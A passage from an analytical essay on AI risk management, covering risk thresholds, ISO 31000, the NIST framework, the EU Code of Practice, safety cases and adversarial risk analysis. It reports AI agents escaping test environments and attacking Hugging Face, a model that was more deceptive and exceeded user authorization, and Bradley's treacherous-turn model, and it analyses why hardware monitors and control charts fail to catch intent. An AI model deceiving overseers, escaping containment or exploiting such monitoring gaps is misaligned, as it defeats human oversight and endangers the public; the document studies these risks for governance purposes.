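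Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. The case for setting a limit in advance is that companies would find it harder to decide after an assessment that whatever risk they found was acceptable. A limit also leaves developers free to find the cheapest way to meet it, whereas a rule that requires a particular safeguard may soon be out of date.

Uncertainty matters less when all the estimates fall on the same side of the limit. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. If the risk is constant from year to year, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600 for every person alive. Even the lower figure is about 100 times the NRC's limit of 5 in 10 million, so the risk exceeds that limit whichever group is right. The disagreement does matter under the British standard,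 because the experts' figure is above the 1 in 10,000 that regulators call unacceptable, while the superforecasters' figure falls in the range where the operator must reduce the risk as far as is practicable.

Choosing the standard is a value judgement that better forecasts won't settle. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. For shipping, officials started from aviation and calculated how much benefit had justified each expected death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work poorly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. A society that expects AI to cure major diseases could reasonably accept more risk from it than from a power station, but the people who bear the risk may not be the ones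 cured.

For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This seems right for misuse, where analysts can at least compare estimates with past attacks. For loss of control of a superintelligence, no developer could demonstrate by any of the methods above that the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000, so a limit would mostly show how far the evidence is from supporting a release.

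Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly set such limits for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and that companies have to prove they comply. AI developers, however, have mostly set their own thresholds. A national regulator would also be setting the limit for people in other countries, who would share the danger but have no say. The International Atomic Energy Agency writes safety standards for reactors everywhere, but many of these standards aren't binding, and the agency leaves the numerical limits to national authorities.

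## What risk-management standards require of AI developers

The main risk-management standards describe which questions a company should ask about its risks, what it should write down and who should decide. They don't set a numerical limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The company chooses its own limit, so it can follow the standards completely and still accept a large risk.

### ISO 31000 and the techniques of IEC 31010

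Under the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, a company should set the scope and criteria of its risk assessment before it starts the four steps of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. For example, a company that wants to let a new model work unattended for days on its customers' computers would first decide which activities to assess, what its objectives are, and how much risk of each kind it is willing to take. When it identifies risks, it should include sources it doesn't control, such as criminals who might hijack the model. Its analysis should also cover how confident it is in its own judgements. After the evaluation, it may choose a treatment, do nothing, gather more information or reconsider its objectives.

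Throughout the process, the company should consult people who know about the risks or could be harmed by them, keep checking its safeguards, and record its decisions. Setting the criteria first makes it harder to adjust them to fit an unwelcome result, although ISO lets a company amend them later. ISO wrote the document as guidelines and doesn't intend it for certification.

To treat a risk, a company may reduce it, share it through insurance, keep it "by informed decision", or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. These options make sense for a business risking its own money, but less sense when strangers would bear the harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) therefore use only the term "risk mitigation", which excludes transferring or accepting a risk because neither reduces harm. For the content of a safety assessment, they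 prefer ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

IEC 31010, a companion to ISO 31000 published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), provides the calculation methods that ISO 31000 leaves out. Last revised in 2019, it describes about 40 techniques and compares how much data, expertise and effort each one needs. The techniques include fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo simulation, the Delphi method and F–N diagrams.

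Another technique is the "bow tie". The analyst writes an unwanted event in the middle, such as the unattended model escaping its restrictions. Possible causes go on the left, consequences go on the right, and each connecting line shows the barriers that should interrupt it. If the same monitoring program appears on five lines, the analyst can see that one fault would weaken all five. IEC 31010 helps a company choose a technique that suits its data, but it can't supply missing data, and different techniques can give very different answers about the same AI risk.

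### Guidance and certificates for AI

In 2023 ISO and the IEC published two standards specifically for AI. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894, follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice at each step. Like ISO 31000, it is only guidance. Its appendices list objectives that an AI system might threaten, such as safety, fairness and privacy, and typical sources of risk, such as opaque models, poor training data and a high degree of automation. For the unattended model, the list of risk sources would prompt the company to ask whether anyone could still understand and interrupt what the model was doing.

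ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. The requirements cover the company's "management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. The company must assess and treat its AI risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out.

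An ISO 42001 auditor certifies how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. A company that tolerates a 1% chance of disaster and one that tolerates a one in a million chance could both pass, provided each sets its criteria and applies them. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to meet Californian and European rules, cites ISO 42001 among the standards that informed its approach.

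Ziosi and colleagues point out that standard-setters wrote both documents mainly with narrow AI in mind. The same is true of much of the work in Europe. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on a separate AI risk-management standard (draft prEN 18228) to support the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These supporting standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards still aren't ready. The postponement didn't affect the separate duties for general-purpose models.

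### The NIST framework and catastrophic risks

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, roles and responsibilities for managing risk.
- Map: work out the context in which people will use the system and what could go wrong there.
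- Measure: test the system and rate how trustworthy it is.
- Manage: decide which risks to avoid, reduce or accept, and act on the decision.

NIST added a profile for generative AI to its framework in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the framework. The framework is voluntary, but insurers or courts may expect a company to follow it as part of taking reasonable care, as Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) argue in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*.

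Under NIST's framework, a company should safely stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage them. NIST lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate, and therefore when to stop. Barrett and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, found that NIST had mostly discussed catastrophic risks as a challenge and offered little detailed guidance. They wrote some guidance themselves on unintended uses and misuse, factors that could make an impact catastrophic, human rights, and reporting of risk factors and incidents.

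One scale for rating the severity of AI impacts adapts a scale NIST already used for information security, adding factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. These additions are meant to address dangers such as correlated failure, in which many important applications rely on the same general-purpose model and fail together. A hospital, a bank and a power company might each rate its own use of the model as a moderate risk without noticing the combined risk.

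Barrett and colleagues deliberately proposed only small, separate pieces of guidance that companies could use immediately without unreasonable cost. They left harder subjects for later versions, including how to measure a system's generality, its potential to improve itself and whether its behaviour matches its designers' goals. This was a sensible way to get something adopted, but the subjects they postponed matter most for superintelligence.

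The Berkeley group later expanded the work into a full profile for general-purpose AI. Under version 1.1, from January 2025, developers should set thresholds for unacceptable risk, look for foreseeable misuse and catastrophic impacts, and have red teams attack the model to find dangerous abilities. They should also track important risks they can't yet measure, and review all of this before each major decision about whether to continue. The profile makes catastrophic risks harder to overlook than NIST's framework does, but developers still pick the thresholds.

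### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns much of this process into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Meta declined to sign that summer.

The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The lead drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's threshold.

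A company must always assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by helping people who previously lacked the skill.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
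- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's fixed list of four risks filled some gaps in companies' own frameworks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four at the time. Meta's omitted loss of control, and Anthropic's didn't address manipulation.

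**Risk modelling.** For each risk, the company writes scenarios and then models the pathways that could lead to harm. A diagram without probabilities, like Barrett and Baum's fault tree, might qualify. The methods must be at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues object that the Code doesn't define which methods count and that experts don't agree either. The glossary does little to clarify this, because it places the state of the art beyond "best practice", which it defines as whatever the providers of such models accept as best. A company could probably defend SaferAI's six-step method, a fault tree or a structured workshop as state of the art.

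**Risk estimation.** The company must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but it may do so in words. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. The Code also allows numerical bands. If a company chose the bands 1–5% and €1–10 billion, the expected loss could range from €10 million to €500 million. A regulator who receives "unlikely" from one company and "1–5%" from another can't tell which model is more dangerous.

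**Acceptance criteria.** For each specified risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Estimates of risk are optional. The company must then explain why staying within these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

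Suppose a company puts a model in a higher tier if it can copy itself to an outside server in at least 10% of attempts. The model succeeds in 3 of 100 tests. With 95% confidence, the true rate under those conditions is below about 7.6%, so the model seems to belong in the lower tier. But if better prompting or tools could raise its success rate by half, the upper limit would be about 11%. A company that took its safety margin seriously would treat the model as already in the higher tier. The Code requires a margin but doesn't say how large, so another company could keep the model in the lower tier based on the same tests.

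If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards or restrict, delay or withdraw the model, and then assess it again. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, describes this as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The company must also judge the "overall" systemic risk. The Code provides no method for combining the individual risks, and adding them up would double-count a scenario in which a model escapes in order to carry out a cyberattack.

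The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must give the reasons the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials don't see only examples the company chose.

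Under the Code, developers can use a shortcut for models that are about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model." The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, but one released before the Code's publication can also qualify if it meets certain other conditions. A new model may therefore count as safe by comparison with one that never went through the Code's assessment.

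The Code also divides responsibility within the company. Whoever monitors the risks at executive level should not also run research or product development. The European Commission considered these provisions unclear enough to publish an interpretation in October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a checklist for companies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

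Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

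Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as required, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were a possible next step. At a meeting on 16 November, AI Office staff updated the Act's advisory forum on enforcement and presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

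The incidents show a weakness in the Code's reporting deadlines, which start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company with worse monitoring therefore has longer to report after an incident. Once aware, the company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the five-day rule applied, the report was due on 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended.

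Four months of enforcement is too short a time to judge whether the Code makes models safer. So far, the Commission has shown that it can get answers from companies, but neither it nor the companies have a complete count of the incidents.

### One risk in three documents

Loss of control only recently became a subject of regulation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the testing organization Apollo Research, list California's SB 53, a bill in the US Senate and the EU's Code among the legal texts that address it. The table compares what the developer of the unattended model would have to document about this risk under ISO 31000, the NIST framework and the Code.

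| | ISO 31000 | NIST framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the risk is | Its effect on the developer's own objectives | Possible impacts in the intended context, including on outsiders | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model |
| How it could happen | Sources, events and consequences | Foreseeable uses and impacts | Scenarios, and a model of the pathways |
| How large it is | Likelihood and consequences, in any form | Likelihood and magnitude, and a note of whatever nobody can measure | Probability and severity, in numbers or words |
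| The limit | The developer's own criteria | The developer's own tolerance | Measurable tiers of capability with a safety margin, and reasons for both |
| The decision | How to treat the risk, or why to keep it | Whether to proceed, and who can switch the system off | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would change that |
| Who sees it | Whomever the developer chooses | Whomever the developer chooses | The AI Office |

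Under ISO 31000, the developer could describe loss of control as a threat to its reputation, rate it as unlikely and buy insurance, though that would be a poor assessment. Under NIST's framework, the developer would at least have to consider people outside the company and assign someone to switch the system off. The Code gives the developer the least discretion, because it must address loss of control and an official can question its reasons.

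All three documents permit an assessment with no numerical estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI. The Code's tiers are based on what a model can do in tests, and a developer could meet every requirement by describing the probability as "low". Two developers with identical tiers may therefore be accepting very different risks, which is the same problem with capability thresholds described earlier.

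The timing of assessments is another problem. The Code requires a company to complete the full assessment before putting a model on the market, but during development the company may rely on lighter tests at points it chooses itself, such as after a certain amount of training. This timing works for misuse by customers, who have no access before release, but not for a model that escapes during training or testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. OpenAI's framework applies "in some cases" to models the company uses only internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

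### Conflicts and gaps

Ziosi and colleagues went through the stages of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems into three kinds: scientists don't agree on what works, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it. The undefined "state of the art" in risk modelling is a problem of the first kind and needs research. More research wouldn't help much with the third kind, for which the obvious remedy is supervision.

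ISO 31000's definition of risk includes better-than-expected outcomes, so it conflicts with the definitions in Guide 51 and the AI Act, which count only harm. A developer who uses ISO's definition can weigh a large expected profit against a small chance of catastrophe within one risk assessment. Under the Act's definition, profit isn't part of the risk, so the developer has to cite it openly when arguing that the risk is acceptable.

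Safety standards also expect a company to start from the product's intended use. The maker of a surgical robot can say who will use it, on whom and in what kind of room, and then set a goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The developer of a general-purpose model leaves most of these choices to its customers. It can list the uses it foresees, but the list will be incomplete, much like Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios.

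The documents differ in what they cover. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 deal with AI systems, which include the tools and software around a model. The Code applies to models, although companies should also consider the surrounding system as far as they can foresee it. Jackson and colleagues assess whole systems, because a model without internet access presents different risks from the same model with control of a customer's computer.

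Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may have found few problems in some areas only because people understand those areas too poorly to say what is wrong. To keep the work manageable, they also left out monitoring, reporting and consultation, which include the subjects of the AI Office's first questions.

Companies may fill some of the gaps themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi's newsletter article *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It would have technical knowledge that governments lack. But since the Code defines best practice as what providers accept, the companies would also be helping to write the rules the AI Office judges them by.

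### Safety cases

When the evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of risk, a developer can be asked for a safety case instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators then had to show why their own platforms were safe, rather than just follow a list of rules.

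In a safety case, a developer divides a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. A developer might claim that a model can't do serious harm outside the company during the next month of training. It could argue that the test computers have no internet connection, that attempts to break out of them have failed, and that staff would notice an escape in time to stop it. A critic can then challenge a particular step, which she couldn't do if the developer gave only a risk estimate of 0.1%. For example, she might ask whether the people who tried to break out were as skilled as the model will be in a month.

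A safety case still requires a limit on acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what is unacceptable. A long chain of claims is also much less certain than any single claim in it, as with Carlsmith's premises.

The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to do the harm in question. Capability tests could show this for earlier models, but the argument stops working as models improve. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the British government's AI Security Institute therefore planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any at the time, concentrating on loss of control. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presents safety cases as a way to put companies' safety frameworks into practice. A framework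 sets out in advance what a company will do, and the company can use a safety case to argue that it did this and that it was enough for a particular model.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents escaped. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

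Its guidelines ask for arguments about three layers of protection: training that discourages misaligned behaviour, isolated computers, and monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure around them:

- A colleague outside the argument's authorship writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to answer.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
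- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI publishes what it learns from serious incidents.

The vetoes could help a lot. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But the reviewers work for the same company and read the same document, so they are likely to miss the same flaws. The dissenting report is also internal, and all the reviewers have an interest in the company's success.

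In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that by November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. It also cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than the previous model and had gone beyond what users authorized. This shows that bad test results can stop a release, but it isn't evidence that safety cases work, because OpenAI made the decision at about the time it published the guidelines.

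### Evidence of process and evidence of lower risk

A safety case can also become a formality, so checking that one exists is not enough. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it omitted the dangers that probably caused the fire, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

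Most of what the AI standards ask for is evidence that a company followed a procedure, such as a certificate, a named risk officer or a completed report. Barrett and colleagues chose this approach openly. Where nobody can yet measure the probability and consequences of a risk, they wanted at least a process that an outsider could verify. That is reasonable, since a company that never looks for a danger is unlikely to reduce it, but there is little data on how much a given procedure reduces the risk.

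Where the effect of a safety measure hasn't been measured, expert opinion is the usual substitute. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of the experts surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. Agreement that audits would reduce a risk doesn't establish the size of the reduction, which could be 5% or 90%.

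The Code does require something closer to a measured effect in the Model Report, where a company has to compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. If attackers completed a harmful task in 40% of attempts against the unprotected model and 4% against the protected one, that would be direct evidence that the safeguards had a large effect on one step of one scenario. The company would still need a risk model to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from that result.

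Incident reports are a less direct measure than they look, because they include only the incidents that companies detect. Suppose a company's agents break out of their restrictions 100 times in a year, and the company detects and reports 20 of those escapes. It then improves both its safeguards and its monitoring. The next year it detects and reports 40 of 50 escapes, so the number of reports doubles even though the number of escapes halves.

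Even if detection is perfect, small counts of escapes can change a lot by chance. A fall from six escapes to two, with the same amount of use, could be chance. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, eight escapes would split at least that favourably between the two periods about 14% of the time. To tell luck from progress, the AI Office would need to know how many escapes each company had, how long its agents ran and what share of escapes its monitoring catches. In November it asked only for the number of escapes.

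## When the source of the risk acts with intent

Engineers developed most of the methods described so far for hazards, such as worn valves, that don't respond to being assessed. In the journal *AI & Society*, Bradley argued that a superintelligence would respond, and that ISO 31000 and similar standards therefore can't manage the risk it poses.

### Bradley's case against ISO 31000

Some of Bradley's objections would apply even to a superintelligence that ignored its overseers' plans. ISO's process starts with identifying risks, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. A risk manager who lacks specific information usually starts from a standard list of risks and refines it with records and expert advice. For AI, the list might include a system that gets onto a network, spreads and takes control of resources. Bradley thought a manager could plan well against that sequence, but that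 a superintelligence would probably attack in a less predictable way.

The next step requires likelihoods and consequences, and there are no data on either. Breaking the catastrophe into parts, as reactor engineers did, doesn't help if the failure itself is unknown. Bradley also complained that risk managers tend to follow one risk at a time and so miss common-mode failures, such as a faulty cable in a chemical plant that damages unrelated backup equipment.

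In his view, human bias affects every step. People overrate their own abilities and credit machines with human qualities such as empathy, so developers may badly underestimate a system that is more capable than they are.

The techniques in IEC 31010, the companion standard to ISO 31000, address part of this problem. Fault trees and Bayesian networks can show how one cause, such as the failure of the power supply shared by the two reactor pumps, defeats several safeguards. Bradley knew about tools such as Monte Carlo simulation but didn't count them as part of the standard process, even though IEC 31010 describes them. The Delphi method can also reduce the bias of individual experts, but not a bias they all share.

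The data are still missing, but Bradley overstates how little people can identify. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without knowing what the moves will be. Barrett and Baum's fault tree likewise lists six conditions required for the kind of catastrophe they model, but not the details of how a superintelligence would attack. People can try to prevent each condition without knowing those details.

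His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a superintelligence could work out which countermeasures its overseers rely on and get around them, as professional criminals and terrorists do. Bradley calls a system "malicious" when its actions are harmful, whether or not it feels hostile. It would pursue its goals without regard for the damage, much as a builder clears a site without hating the ants that live there.

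### Attackers who adapt

Terrorism analysts had already run into this problem. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods from reactor safety and calculated the risk to possible targets as

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. SaferAI's formula for AI misuse also multiplies factors of this kind. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, which reviews more than 60 articles and reports, found that the literature still centres on these three factors.

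*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticizes the formula, partly because it ignores correlations between the factors. Suppose a site's guards are away on half of all nights. An attempt succeeds 90% of the time without them and 10% with them, so the average vulnerability is 50%. But an attacker who watches the site and waits for the guards to leave will succeed 90% of the time.

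Attackers may also use the assessment itself. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, which he expects to be well defended, and the bottom two, which look too difficult, so he carries out the third. This makes the ranking wrong however skilled the experts are. If the attacker is instead unsure of his own chances and copies whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will turn out to be right.

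Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers may know things the defender doesn't. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has records of two kinds of attack, but only the attackers know which of their people carried out each one.

| Successful attacks | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| By elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
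| By ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with plan B as with plan A. A defender who sees only the totals would strengthen the defences against plan A, which would roughly double both groups' success rate if it drove them to plan B.

Attackers can also do research before they choose. Suppose plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The attacker cares only about succeeding. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Since B looks like the attacker's better option, a simple analysis recommends defending against B alone. This is the best choice if the attacker can't learn any more, but if he can find out that B will fail, he will try A instead. Brown and Cox's numbers imply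 these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Defend against B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that he picks A if both plans would work. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that means splitting the defence.

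They also conclude that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, because he then sometimes calls off the attack. Their numbers don't support this, because he calls off only attacks that would have failed, and research raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to $1 - 0.7 \times 0.4$, or 72%.

*Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell et al., 2010) defends the use of probabilistic risk analysis against terrorism while admitting its limits. It argues that there is no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of an engineering failure, since both judgements depend on what the analyst knows. Brown and Cox's example partly supports this view, because it uses ordinary probabilities to find the better defence. The simple analysis went wrong by fixing the probability of each attack before considering how the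 attacker would choose.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Cox recommended that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose the defence that gives the best result, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. This requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe a method for a defender who doesn't know. She assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims, beliefs and resources, and works out what each possible attacker would do in response to each defence. This gives her $p(a \mid d)$, the probability of attack $a$ if she chooses defence $d$. She then picks the defence with the lowest expected loss:

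$$d^* = \arg\min_d \sum_a p(a \mid d)\, L(d, a)$$

Here $L(d,a)$ is the average loss from attack $a$ against defence $d$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she can protect either a power station or an embassy. A successful attack would cause $100 million in damage at the power station and $60 million at the embassy. Attacks succeed 50% of the time against an unprotected site and 10% of the time against a protected one. The attacker can see which site she has protected. She thinks he is equally likely to want as much damage as possible or to want publicity. If he wants publicity, he values a success at the embassy ten times as much as one at the power station.

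| Protected site | He wants damage | He wants publicity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | Attacks the embassy: $30 million | Attacks the embassy: $30 million | $30 million |
| Embassy | Attacks the power station: $50 million | Attacks the embassy: $6 million | $28 million |

The defender should protect the embassy. If neither site had protection, the two kinds of attacker would choose different targets, so an analyst using the three-factor formula might put the threat at 50% for each site. The analyst would then protect the power station and expect an average loss of $20 million. The average loss would actually be $30 million, because an attacker who wants damage would switch to the embassy. But if the defender thought it more than about 55% likely that the attacker wanted damage, she should protect the power station.

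Game theory also models opponents who respond to each other, but it usually assumes that they know each other's aims, or at least share the same beliefs about them. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic when opponents hide information. They also say that game theory tends to recommend expensive defences because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender can account for uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions, such as a one in three chance that he doesn't think strategically. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to insiders, whose position is closer to that of an AI already working within a company.

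A defender facing a superintelligence would have to list aims and actions that she may be unable to imagine. Banks and colleagues say that even with human opponents, the hardest part is estimating the probabilities of their actions. Studies suggest that people rarely reason more than two levels deep about one another ("he thinks that I think"), except in highly structured games such as chess. A defender facing a human can therefore usually stop at two levels, but a superintelligence might reason much more deeply.

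### Watching for preparations

Harding, a security researcher, called security risk management a "dangerously overrated and broken paradigm" and preferred to focus on the attacker rather than on possible harmful events. Security Solutions Media published a similar argument, saying that crime rose in areas that introduced security risk management. This is weak evidence, because areas with rising crime have the most reason to introduce it.

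Harding's alternative, criminal threat management, assumes that determined criminals will eventually get past any fixed defence. But they tend to follow a similar sequence, in which they form an intention, choose a target, gather information, plan, prepare and often rehearse. Each stage gives defenders a chance to notice and intervene before the attack.

Bradley built his "treachery threat model" on this idea. It is meant to catch a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. Such an AI would know that its release depended on good behaviour, so passing a safety test would show little about what it would do afterwards. Bradley therefore wanted developers to instil human values before a system could deceive them, and then to watch for signs that it was departing from those values.

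He also drew on "artificial stupidity", a proposal by Trazzi and Yampolskiy to limit an AI's hardware, remove its ability to improve itself and bias it towards friendliness. Operators would monitor these limits continuously. If a measurement changed significantly, they could try to correct the AI's behaviour, block some of its abilities or switch it off.

In Bradley's example, sensors record the AI's power use, processor use and clock speed. A separate AI analyses the readings and alerts a human, who decides whether to intervene. The sensors and the second AI must be completely isolated from the AI they monitor. Someone also has to watch the human, because control over an emerging superintelligence could give her enormous power.

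Bradley suggested detecting unusual readings with a Shewhart chart, a control chart that factories use to notice when a process has changed. It plots measurements over time, with a line at the normal average and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. A reading outside the limits sets off an alarm.

If one measurement follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of readings fall outside the limits by chance even when nothing has changed. At one reading a second, that gives

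$$86{,}400 \times 0.0027 \approx 233$$

false alarms a day, or about one every six minutes. Three independent measurements would give about 700. Nobody could investigate each of these properly.

Plotting the average of each minute's 60 readings on the chart reduces false alarms to about four a day for a single measurement, provided the readings are independent. Averaging also removes most of the random variation, which makes lasting changes easier to see. But four false alarms a day is still more than 1,400 a year. If the AI turned treacherous once in that year, the staff would have to recognize one real alarm among all the false ones.

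Real power use is less regular than this. It changes whenever customers send more requests or a new task begins, so a chart based on a quiet day would produce many more alarms. An engineer could adjust the limits for the expected workload, but would then be more likely to miss harmful activity that looked like ordinary work.

### Whether intent leaves a trace

Hardware readings are poor evidence of intent even when they are accurate. An AI uses about as much power to write a fraudulent email as an honest one. The sensors might detect a large unauthorized calculation, but they couldn't show its purpose. Harding's method works for burglars partly because they have to visit the building to learn about it. An AI that already works inside a company may have all the information it needs and may be able to plan during its ordinary computation.

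A treacherous turn might also give no warning at all. Bayes' theorem shows what good behaviour can tell us:

$$\text{odds of treachery after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{treacherous})}{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{loyal})}$$

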